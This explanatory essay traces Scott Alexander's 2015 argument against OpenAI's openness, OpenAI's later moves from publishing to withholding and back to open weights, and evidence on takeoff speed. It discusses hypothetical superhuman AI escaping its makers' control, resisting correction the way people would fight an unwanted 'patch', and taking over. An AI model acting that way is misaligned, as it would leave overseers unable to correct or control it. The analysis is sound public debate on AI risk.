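# Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" and how its critique of early OpenAI aged

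## What did OpenAI promise in 2015, and what did the post argue against it?

*Should AI Be Open?* is an essay on artificial intelligence (AI) that the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in December 2015. It discusses OpenAI, now the company behind ChatGPT but then a nonprofit research organisation a few days old. OpenAI's founders wanted to spread advanced AI as widely as possible so that nobody could dominate everyone else by being the only one to have it. Alexander argued that this plan was dangerous if AI could go from weak to superhuman quickly and its makers would struggle to control it, because sharing the technology would then give it to whoever was least careful.

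Alexander, who writes under his first and middle names, started Slate Star Codex in 2013. It became a central forum of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning well and, often, in the risks of AI. Its readers also included senior people in the technology industry, such as Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's two founding co-chairs, who has praised the blog.

The worry came largely from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. The control problem is the difficulty of making a powerful AI do what its makers intend and accept correction. Bostrom thought much depended on how quickly machines went from human level to far beyond it. He called the transition fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took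 months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. For the argument about openness, two categories are enough. A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, is a jump from weak to far-superhuman AI within days or months. A slow takeoff is a rise to superhuman AI over years, with many developers at similar levels along the way.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. In its founding statement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company, free to pursue what was best for humanity because it owed nobody a financial return. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher from Google, was its research director. Donors had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. In a later account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI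 (2024) wrote that Musk had suggested announcing $1 billion, and that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors.

OpenAI's founding statement made a fairly mild commitment to openness. OpenAI said that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The statement did not require researchers to publish or commit OpenAI to releasing a finished system. The legal wording was looser still. In its certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, which California's attorney general later received with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), OpenAI said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". It went further in its 2016 application for tax-exempt status, quoted in an Associated Press story, ABC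 News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. There, OpenAI said it would regularly release its research results and share its software under open source licences.

Two wordings of OpenAI's founding statement seem to have circulated from the start. On OpenAI's website today, the aim is for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and that copy ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". Reporters quoted the same ending the following day in AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit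 AI research company* (2015), dated 11 December, already has the line without "safely". Alexander quoted the shorter wording. In the longer one, the founders had already granted, at least in principle, that safety might limit sharing.

Altman set no such limit in an interview he and Musk gave to the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. Musk said they wanted AI to be widespread and that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said it would then be "open source and useable by everyone" instead of by Google alone. OpenAI would make all its work available to everyone, but people who adapted it would not have to share their changes.

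Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. Alexander attacked this promise of safety through many AIs, which went much further than encouraging researchers to publish.

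### What "open" could mean

In the 2015 debate, "open source AI" loosely meant publishing AI research, code and finished systems for anyone to use. The phrase fits ordinary software better than AI, because software consists mainly of source code. The OECD's *AI openness* explains that an AI model also involves documentation, training data and weights, and that a developer can open or restrict each separately. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output.

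Two narrower terms have since become useful. Open weights means releasing a model's parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Open research means publishing methods, algorithms and results, with or without the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts an open-weight model as open source only if its terms also leave people free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires all the necessary code and data along with the parameters.

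Alexander does not draw these distinctions. He writes of open-sourcing "AI findings", and in his examples a set of plans goes onto the internet at one point and a working program at another. The difference matters to the argument because someone with plans still needs the computers, data and engineers to carry them out, while someone with a finished model needs only the hardware to run it.

### The argument against sharing

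Alexander opens with a fable based on *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs. In it, some rich and educated people around 1920 take Wells seriously and fear that the first nation with the bomb will rule the world. They pay for their own research and learn that a bomb needs uranium, which has so few sources that one country could control them all. Their physicists then find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone who understands the principles could build from Model T Ford parts. A slight mistake in building it usually blows up the whole hemisphere. Satisfied that nobody can now monopolise atomic weapons, the elites send instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

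The fable is incomplete as an argument because Alexander assumes that the device is easy to build and that the usual mistake kills everyone. He spends the rest of the essay trying to show that AI might be like that.

Alexander starts with the worry that a Dr. Evil might use superhuman AI. Musk, Altman and Levy had all talked about who would use such an AI "as if it were a microwave". Alexander feared an AI that nobody controlled. He thought that if anyone at all, even Dr. Evil, turned out to have a usable level of control over the first superintelligence, the right response would be tears of joy.

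So he replaces Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and will test his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests saves years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. According to Alexander, the hope had always been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage.

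Publication takes that advantage away. Suppose Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles of AI and puts its results on the internet, but holds off on building a superintelligence until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the results and runs them on a supercomputer. Once everyone can run existing designs at full power, the most careless person in the world will be the first to do it. If this is right, Altman's reply to Levy fails, because many well-behaved AIs can restrain a bad one only while they are of roughly equal strength, and a single careless launch could end that. Alexander does assume a good deal by giving Dr. Amoral a supercomputer and a design that works the first time.

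The race is deadly only if there is little time to correct mistakes, so Alexander next argues for a hard takeoff. He cites evolution as a precedent. It took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only a few tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He imagines an IQ scale for animals based on how much evolutionary work each level required, with nematodes at 1, cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Nearly every difference that matters in practice is at the very top of the scale.

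He adds that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence seems to have taken little new design. Natural selection found what he calls "a few stupid hacks", such as a bigger brain, and then ran into obstacles that computers don't face, such as the width of the birth canal. Once researchers knew the principles for building a machine as intelligent as a cow, they might reach human intelligence by changing a line of code to set the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding one more zero. Giving everyone their own AI would then be pointless, because too little time would pass between the first useful AI and AIs that nobody controls.

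This is a good argument that small changes in design can produce large changes in ability, but it is weaker evidence about how long those changes take. Humans spent most of the millennia between the spear and the bomb accumulating knowledge, with brains of about the same size, and a developer who multiplies the neuron count by ten also needs roughly ten times the hardware.

The other half of Alexander's case is the control problem. Programmers complain that computers do what you tell them, not what you meant. Alexander notes that Google Maps still sometimes sends people over a cliff, even though its task is simple, excellent engineers have worked on it for years, and tens of millions of users test it daily. Google then patches the program. An AI with a similarly perverse drive might well realize that its makers hadn't intended it, but that would give it no reason to change. Alexander compares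 this to aliens who arrive, explain that they created us and meant us to eat our children, and ask us to line up for the corrective gene. We would fight them, and an AI more powerful than us might fight our patches.

A fast takeoff makes this worse. Careful work on a cow-level AI may not carry over to a superhuman one, which has many more ways to cause trouble. Developers would therefore need to test at the lower level for a long time before going further, and they would not get that time if the program were public.

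Alexander also responded to the harms that OpenAI wanted to prevent. He argued that a company that dominated AI might later be outcompeted, as Microsoft was by Apple and Google after people had expected it to take over the internet. Inequality seemed to him an odd fear about software, which costs almost nothing to copy, even if the rich end up with premium versions. He thought the government could break up or regulate a company that became too powerful, unless the company outgrew the US military before anyone noticed, which would itself be a fast takeoff. If Google did secretly take over the world, Alexander would have preferred constitutional government, but he did not think rule by Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would be nearly as bad as the likely destruction of the human race.

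In this passage, Alexander relies on the government to restrain companies. He says little about the chance that a government might monopolise AI, even though that was the fear in his own fable. He answers that the United States was once the only nuclear power and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage.

### Four possible worlds

The argument depends on two things, how fast AI improves and how hard it is to control, and they can combine in four ways.

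| | Control is hard | Control is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | The main case. Publishing lets the most careless developer go first, and the likely result is extinction. | A brief mention. One user could overpower governments, so Dr. Evil is a real danger and nobody should give him the research. |
| **Slow takeoff** | Not discussed. | Many AIs at similar levels. Who controls them is the main question, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense here. |

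Alexander leaves out the combination of slow progress and hard control because he assumes that slow progress would make control manageable. If AI "saunters lazily" up to superhuman level, he writes, people will probably be able to tweak their many AIs until they cooperate. He could be wrong, since developers might work on the problem for years without solving it, or might release new systems faster than they learn to correct the old ones. Openness would then both help and hurt. Outside researchers could study the models and find their faults, but careless developers could run the same models and nobody could recall them. Of the four combinations, this one is arguably the closest to what happened over the following decade.

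Alexander attaches no numbers to his trade-off. The following inequality is the present writer's own illustration and does not come from the essay. Let *p* be the chance that we live in the fast-and-hard world, *a* the extinction risk that openness adds there, and *b* the risk of domination that secrecy adds in the other worlds. Openness is then the worse policy if

*p* × *a* × (loss from extinction) > (1 − *p*) × *b* × (loss from domination).

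If *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, and the loss is 100 from extinction and 10 from domination, then the left side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, so secrecy is better. If permanent rule by one company or state would instead be half as bad as extinction, a loss of 50, the right side rises to 4.5 and openness is better.

Alexander's conclusion requires *p* to be only about 5 per cent with the first set of losses, but to exceed 20 per cent with the second. The conclusion therefore depends as much on his brief treatment of monopoly and corporate rule as on his case for a hard takeoff. It also depends heavily on *a*, which counts only the risk that openness adds, so keeping the research secret gains very little if Dr. Amoral would build superintelligent AI first anyway.

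### Two versions of the text

Alexander seems to have had second thoughts about his wording on how large *p* had to be. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), as the Future of Life Institute reposted it under the date 17 December, sets out the trade-off and then takes a side: "Unfortunately, I think we live in a different world", one where AI becomes superhuman very quickly and is very hard to control without preparation. In the version now on the blog, he only asks what happens if progress is not slow and control is not easy. The repost appears to preserve the original, because a long extract copied to another blog on 26 December, also titled *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), contains the same assertion, and the first reader comment under the current text still quotes a sentence in its older form.

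The example of a hard takeoff changed too. In both versions, a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started to build a ring around the sun by 1 February. In the older version it has also "solved P = NP", the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In the newer one it has instead proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Some edits made the essay milder, but at least one made it harsher. Alexander originally wrote that a hard takeoff makes OpenAI's strategy look "a lot more problematic", and he now writes that the strategy "stops being useful". The argument for caution still holds after the change from assertion to question, because it only requires a fast-and-hard world to be a serious possibility, not the most likely one.

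Both versions end unhappily. Alexander had spoken to people in the field and got the impression that competition was heating up, with various Dr. Amorals moving faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI therefore looked to him like an act of desperation, with Dr. Good gambling on help from academics and open source programmers to pull ahead and make room for at least some safety research. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, since a Dr. Good who is already behind has no lead to lose by publishing. Alexander allowed that the founders, who were "pretty clued-in" about AI risk, might know something he did not. He hoped that they would not skimp on safety research, and that they had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". The founding statement described no such process, though within weeks the founders were privately discussing how long to stay open.

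## Why did OpenAI become less open, and were its reasons the post's?

On 2 January 2016, about two weeks after the post appeared, Demis Hassabis emailed Elon Musk a link to it. Hassabis ran DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory that Musk feared more than any other. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He said Alexander had made some of the more obvious points well, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the documents in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

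Musk forwarded the email within minutes to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and Sutskever replied in under an hour. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI. This is a fair summary of Alexander's argument, except that Alexander's Dr. Amoral is careless rather than unscrupulous and Alexander assumed the hardware would be available.

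Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

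So OpenAI's founders knew Alexander's argument within weeks, and at least two of them privately accepted that openness would have to end. But the post probably did not give them the idea. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 email in which Altman wrote that the founders would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. On 20 November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. This requirement was close to the process for withholding results that Alexander hoped for four weeks later, although the founders left it out of their public announcement.

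The remark about recruitment fits the other emails. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A cynical reader could conclude that openness was a recruiting tool from the start. Or the founders may have meant what they said about sharing and seen no danger in publishing early work, since nothing OpenAI had in 2016 could hurt anyone.

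They shared some of their doubts with the press. In March 2016, a fact checker for Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. The draft added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk approved the wording. Three months earlier, Altman had promised Levy that the technology itself would be open to everyone.

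OpenAI first published the January exchange in March 2024 in reply to Musk's lawsuit, with Hassabis's name hidden. It wanted to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the body of its post, OpenAI quoted Sutskever's sentence but cut it off just before the part about recruitment.

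### Hardware, money and the Charter

The growing need for computing power soon gave the founders a reason to be less open that does not appear in Alexander's post. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was short of key ideas, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that an academic laboratory had once been able to compete with Google because a bigger cluster only let Google run more experiments, but that researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single large experiment. As a result, he wrote, the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

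OpenAI (2024) wrote that it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars. It agreed with Musk that summer to create a for-profit company, but they fell out over who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company inside the nonprofit, with a limit on what investors could earn.

The change in hardware also somewhat weakens Alexander's safety case for secrecy, while making the commercial case much stronger. If training an advanced model takes a huge cluster, publishing the method does little for a careless amateur, and large competitors are best able to use it.

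In the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of the principles it would follow, OpenAI first formally warned that it would publish less. It said it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It did not say what the concerns were or who would weigh them.

A different clause of the Charter is closer to the post's argument. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander's example of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral describes the same kind of race, but OpenAI's promise applies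 only if the project ahead is another Dr. Good.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first acted on the warning on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company was releasing a paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withholding the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

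OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It quoted its Charter's warning that it would publish less, and called the decision to withhold the model's weights an experiment that might turn out to be wrong. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences.

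In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model while watching for misuse. It also gave selected partners early access to the larger versions.

| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The full model might be misused to deceive people at scale. |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model about this good. |
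| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far. |

The partners' results were mixed. OpenAI reported in August that researchers at Cornell had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, so the study measured what the model could do with human help.

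Synced (2019), a technology news site, reported the release of the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. OpenAI said that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and that this small difference made it more willing to release the model. But a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

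OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse is weaker than it sounds, because the public had only had access to the smaller versions of GPT-2 and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Other developers had also released language models larger than GPT-2 by then, so holding back the full version any longer would have achieved little.

Many researchers had disliked the decision from the start. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the machine learning library Keras, was among those who called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, argued that it hurt students and academics with few resources and did little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild the model from published ideas. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident that people would use the model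 more for good than for harm. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made the most careful case against OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He granted a point very like Alexander's fable, that the Earth would be a graveyard if people could build an atom bomb from parts and instructions easily found online. But text generators deceive people rather than physically destroy things, and he thought the best defence against deception was for everyone to know about it. Photoshop had done limited damage because people knew that photographs could be faked.

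Zhang also argued that, without some other form of control, refusing to publish only delays a technology by months or years until someone else discovers it. More than five groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months, which supports his argument. It also weakens Alexander's hopes for secrecy, because even if Dr. Good keeps his work secret, he has only a limited time to finish his tests.

OpenAI's list of dangers covered only what people might do with GPT-2. It didn't include an AI escaping its makers' control, which was Alexander's main fear, and it reads more like a mild version of the Dr. Evil problem he had set aside. The staged release was closer to his post's concerns in that OpenAI said it wanted to give developers of future powerful models a test case.

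### GPT-3 and the move to selling access

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, private and sold access to it. In June 2020 it launched an application programming interface (API), through which customers send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get text back.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse through the API, but could not adjust access to a model after releasing it. It reviewed applications before they went live and said it would cut off customers who used the models for harassment, deception or spam.

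The second reason is the weakest. It explains why most people would not have benefited from the weights, but not why OpenAI kept them from those who would have. The third reason has held up better. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on open-weight models, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI would never have seen what they were doing.

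In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products and services. Other customers could still use the API. But OpenAI, founded partly to keep Google from having the best AI to itself, had now given another technology giant privileged access to its strongest model.

Openness could also serve OpenAI's commercial interests. In an October 2022 email to the board, Altman proposed releasing an open model, partly to discourage rivals from releasing theirs and to make it harder for new efforts to raise money. An incumbent can hurt a start-up by giving away what the start-up hopes to sell, so it is difficult to treat openness as generous and secrecy as selfish.

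### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

OpenAI withheld much more when it announced GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* described the model's abilities, limitations and safety properties, but not its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It had already stopped releasing the weights of its main language models, and now it was giving up much of its open research as well.

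The next day, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023). He said GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to become more important as it got easier to do great harm with the models. Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be unbelievably potent, and he thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

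Sutskever repeated the distinction between present and future models at Stanford that April. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that open source kept power from concentrating among those who build AI, but that opening powerful future models would be irresponsible. He added that current capabilities were not that high, and OpenAI was closed anyway.

These remarks are the best evidence on OpenAI's motives, because Sutskever had little to gain from admitting that competition came first. He still held, as he had in his 2016 email, that openness should end as AI became powerful, but by his own account OpenAI closed before AI was powerful enough for safety to require it. He did not mention a hard takeoff to The Verge, and the harm he described was again harm that people would do with AI.

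Critics thought the secrecy created safety risks of its own. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that without knowing the training data, people could not tell where GPT-4 was likely to fail. Sutskever agreed that having more people study the models had merit, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not think individual companies should be making such decisions.

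### Back to open weights

OpenAI never closed completely. It released the weights of CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech, but kept its main language models to itself. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sutskever had said almost the opposite two years earlier. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks gave Fortune a commercial explanation, that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

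On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in two sizes of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by training it further in biology and cyberattacks. Even then it did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and stayed below the level the company classed as high risk. The researchers concluded that the release might increase the biological capabilities available in open models, but only slightly. In October 2025 OpenAI released versions of gpt-oss that classify content according to a safety policy.

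The test addresses a problem that OpenAI had described in its 2024 comment: anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a developer should test what a malicious user could turn it into. OpenAI now had something like the process Alexander had wanted in 2015 for deciding what to share, but it used the process on models weaker than its best, and mainly to assess the danger of misuse.

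In a new set of principles in April 2026, Altman left himself room to change course again. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes the principles as saying that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". ChatAI took this to mean that OpenAI could restrict access to its models for safety or security.

The May 2026 verdict in Musk v. Altman was based on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise by becoming less open. Musk's case on openness would have been awkward anyway, because he had approved both Sutskever's email and Brockman's draft for Wired.

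Alexander returned to the subject on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, in March 2023, two weeks before GPT-4 came out. OpenAI had just published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which promised more caution as its systems grew stronger and said that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. Alexander asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had issued a statement on climate change, promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once the threat became serious. Environmentalists would be glad to read it, but would then wonder why the company was still producing oil.

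OpenAI had become more secretive, as Alexander wanted Dr. Good to be, but it was still building and selling stronger models, which pushed its competitors to hurry too.

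## Were the post's assumptions about sudden progress and control right?

Alexander's argument assumed that AI would improve suddenly and be hard to control, and that careful and careless developers were different people. Early critics raised objections relevant to each assumption, and there is now enough evidence to check whether the assumptions were right.

### Sudden progress

Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who was campaigning for transparency in AI, including open source code, replied to the post in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. He expected the first human-level AI to need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. The winner of the race to build it would already be using that power fairly efficiently, leaving little room for explosive growth in either hardware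 or efficiency. He added that an AI also needs knowledge, which it can gather only as fast as it can interact with the world.

Hibbard also answered Alexander's argument about the extra zero, pointing out that in mammals the number of connections per neuron rises with brain size. If AI is anything like a brain, ten times the neurons would take more than ten times the resources.

On this view, Dr. Amoral could download the plans and still have no machine to run them on. If he did get one, its size and its interactions with the outside world would expose him. Hibbard thought governments could find and stop secret projects as long as the public insisted on it.

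In the comments under *Should AI Be Open?*, a reader called Gbdub objected to the scaling argument. Alexander had told another commenter that the step from rat to human differs in kind from the step from flatworm to rat. Gbdub asked how that fitted with the idea that superintelligence might need only one more zero in the code, and suggested that adding neurons to a cow's brain might only produce a very smart cow. Gbdub argued that if size were what mattered, we would hear more about the "Blue Whale Space Program", and a tiny dog would not be smarter than a cow.

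The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because a steady rise in ability can make a new kind of action possible once it passes some threshold. But Gbdub did find a weak point in Alexander's argument, which assumes that cow-level AI would contain nearly all the principles that human-level AI requires. Alexander gave little reason to think it would.

His own example allows a rough test. The first version of *Should AI Be Open?* said the cow-level AI of 1 January could recognise certain objects in pictures and find its way around a complex environment, which fairly describes the AI of 2015. The current version omits that description but has the AI prove the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Together, the two versions put one month between the AI of 2015 and the proof.

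On 20 November 2026, almost eleven years after the post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

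Alexander used his example to define a hard takeoff, not to forecast one, so he didn't get a date wrong. But he did write in the original post that he thought AI would become superhuman very quickly, and the last decade counts against that. His comparison with vehicles fits the record better. He pointed out that people needed all of history up to nineteenth-century Britain to build a vehicle as fast as a human, and only four more years to build one twice as fast.

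Progress just before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did look sudden. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new result about prime numbers while trying. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. The proof came about three months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, noted that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

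The abilities behind a surprising result can build up for years before anyone recognizes their combined effect, so a surprising result is not in itself a takeoff. Yudkowsky's argument is more relevant to future progress.

### Scale, and a possible faster phase

The post deserves credit for the idea that scaling would greatly advance AI. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. This stage, called pretraining, is closer to Alexander's single line of code than to a long series of separate inventions for separate abilities.

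Pachocki measures the result by log-perplexity. As a model reads a text it has not trained on, it gives a probability *p* to each token, or piece of text, that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. The last column below converts his figures into a typical probability, assuming he used natural logarithms, which are standard.

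| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Ten percentage points separate GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from groundbreaking mathematics. This looks a lot like Alexander's IQ scale for animals, which puts *Homo erectus* a tenth of a point below modern humans.

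The likeness is partly misleading because log-perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason through a problem before answering. Developers had to find those methods, which supports Gbdub's argument.

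Pretraining progress then sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. Pachocki thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

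The new trend is less than a year old, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the test. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Other evidence also points to faster progress. *METR Time Horizons* estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a human. That length used to double about every seven months, but for models released in 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no change.

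METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

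This is still far from a hard takeoff. If task length doubles every three and a half months, it grows by about 22 per cent a month and takes about three years to increase a thousandfold. A hard takeoff would require the pace to keep rising as AI took over more of the research, which now seems much more likely than it did in 2016.

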